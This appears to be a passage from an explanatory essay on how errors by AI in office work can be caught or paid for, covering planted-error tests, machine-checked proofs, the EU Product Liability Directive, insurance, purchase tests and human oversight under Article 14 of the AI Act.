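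An automated reviewer can be wrong too, so someone has to test it. Planted errors work well for this because a machine can go through thousands of them without getting tired. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, it probably catches between 88% and 92% of all errors of that kind. The test is a poor guide to how well it catches other kinds.

A second AI reviewer adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. Checking the output against an independent record, such as a list of current maintenance procedures, is more likely to catch an error the first reviewer missed.

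For some software, a machine-checked proof removes most of the need to trust the AI. A person or an AI writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do or must never do. The AI then writes a proof that the code meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so the AI can make mistakes along the way without a faulty proof being accepted.

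Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

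That guarantee is strong, but it covers only memory errors in those programs. It doesn't show that the library does everything its users want, and people still have to decide whether the specification requires the right thing. A specification for the script that merges two tables of patient data might require every row of the result to come from one of the original tables. A script that silently dropped half the patients could still be correctly proved to meet that specification.

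Most office work has no such specification. Nobody has an exact definition of a fair summary or a sensible recommendation, so proofs will help programmers much more than people who write reports.

### Making companies liable

Liability moves a loss from the person who suffers it to a company that could have prevented it. In the example of the insurer that uses AI to decide claims, 1% of decisions are wrong, and each error costs the customer $300 and the insurer $50. A $1 check that catches every error isn't worth making for the insurer, because it saves an average of only $0.50 per decision. If customers could recover their losses from the insurer, the check would become worth making once more than one in six wronged customers did so. If only one in ten noticed the error and recovered their loss, the insurer would still skip the check.

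The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) makes companies liable for defective software, including AI. It covers products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

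Several rules make it harder for a company to escape liability. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company can't exclude its liability to injured people by contract, and it remains responsible for software updates under its control, including safety updates it failed to supply. But it has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

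But the directive covers only some kinds of harm: death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and loss of data that people don't use professionally. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, purely financial losses fall outside it. Most of the errors that good-enough AI produces in offices would therefore cost the supplier nothing under these rules:

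| Harm from an AI error | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective diagnostic tool leads to an untreated cancer | Yes, as personal injury |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, as loss of private data |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| An invented citation costs a client money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
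| A wrong figure leads a firm to choose a bad supplier | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Victims may still have claims under contracts or other national laws. But the insurer in the example would have no new reason to check, because its customers lose only money.

The directive also affects who has a reason to check. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so an injured user who ignored obvious errors could receive less. But it cannot reduce compensation because someone else was also at fault. If a doctor neglects their duty to check a defective tool's output and a patient is harmed, the tool's maker still owes the patient just as much.

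EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many seem likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), in a vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

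Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and people can generally sue a company only under national law. The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. For example, Finland doesn't allow the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany does, except for genetic engineering. Nicolas expects that only court decisions will show when a software error justifies compensation.

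The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared a harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call dangerous junk rather than innovation. The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari's worry about adding more rules is reasonable, but rules for suppliers don't by themselves compensate the people their products harm.

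It can also be hard to tell which company should pay. A bank's agent may combine one company's model with another's software and the bank's own instructions. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses this problem with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who wants new liability rules. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage, and the companies then divide it among themselves.

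Companies can also shift losses onto customers. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. This gives customers a reason to choose agents carefully, but only if they read the warning and can tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one.

### Insurance, professional rules and purchasing

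A company that buys insurance against AI errors pays a premium whether or not an error occurs, so a risk it might otherwise ignore becomes a regular cost. Suppose its AI produces 100,000 outputs a year, and each undetected error costs $400. If 0.5% of outputs contain an undetected error, the insurer expects to pay out $200,000 a year. If the company shows that better checks have cut the rate to 0.1%, the expected payout falls to $40,000, and the insurer can afford a large discount. An insurer with many such customers can also learn which AI systems cause the most claims, which a single buyer could not find out alone.

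In practice, insurers may have too little data to set such prices, or may refuse the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives a company more reason to prevent errors, since it bears the losses itself, but leaves victims unpaid if the company can't afford to compensate them. Some insurers are trying to set standards instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. In Europe, Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance policies for exclusions now that the directive covers software and lost data.

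Insurance can also make companies more careless, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers limit this by making customers bear part of each loss and by charging more after a claim. Both measures depend on someone noticing the error and tracing it to the AI.

Professional rules penalize lawyers for errors in work they sign, which should make them willing to pay for tools that check citations properly. But the AI's supplier is affected only if lawyers then switch tools.

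Large buyers can write contracts that require tests before purchase and refunds for errors afterwards. A simple rule would be to accept a system only if it completes 300 test tasks without an error. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would pass this test only about 5% of the time, but one that is wrong 0.5% of the time would also fail nearly 80% of the time. A test with 2,000 tasks that allows up to 12 errors distinguishes the two systems much better. The worse system would pass about 4% of the time and the better one about 79%.

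Few small firms can prepare and mark 2,000 test tasks, but a health service or a group of public agencies can do so and publish the results for everyone else. Suppliers will tune their systems to pass a published test unless the buyer keeps changing the tasks. Refunds depend on somebody finding the errors, and may be small compared with the harm. Deloitte's partial refund, for example, went to the government rather than to jobseekers.

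### Requiring people to supervise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can supervise them effectively during use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output too much, which the article names as automation bias.

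These rules don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in May 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the law, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on how suppliers manage quality, had appeared.

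Once it applies, Article 14 could also strengthen claims for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient harmed by a medical AI that doctors could not properly supervise might be able to use that presumption.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that they ask people to do things that, according to the evidence, people can't do reliably, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. Green argued that these policies also do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the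 error.

The evidence on routine approval largely supports the first part of this argument. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so being aware of it is a weak remedy. The second part is harder to test, because nobody can observe how many of these systems agencies would have adopted without a promise of human oversight.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that it requires *effective* supervision, which the supplier must make possible. A system that people can't supervise effectively breaks the law, however many supervisors are assigned to it. Supervisors can also be useful without catching every error, for example by hearing an appeal or stopping a system that has obviously failed. Dropping the requirement wouldn't stop agencies from using AI, and might leave the people affected with nobody to turn to.

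This reply works only if someone tests whether the supervision is effective. Green similarly proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. An agency that uses an algorithm to screen benefit claims could gather this evidence by planting wrong decisions among real ones and counting how many of the planted ones caseworkers reverse. If they reversed only one in seven, the agency would have little basis for calling their approval a safeguard.
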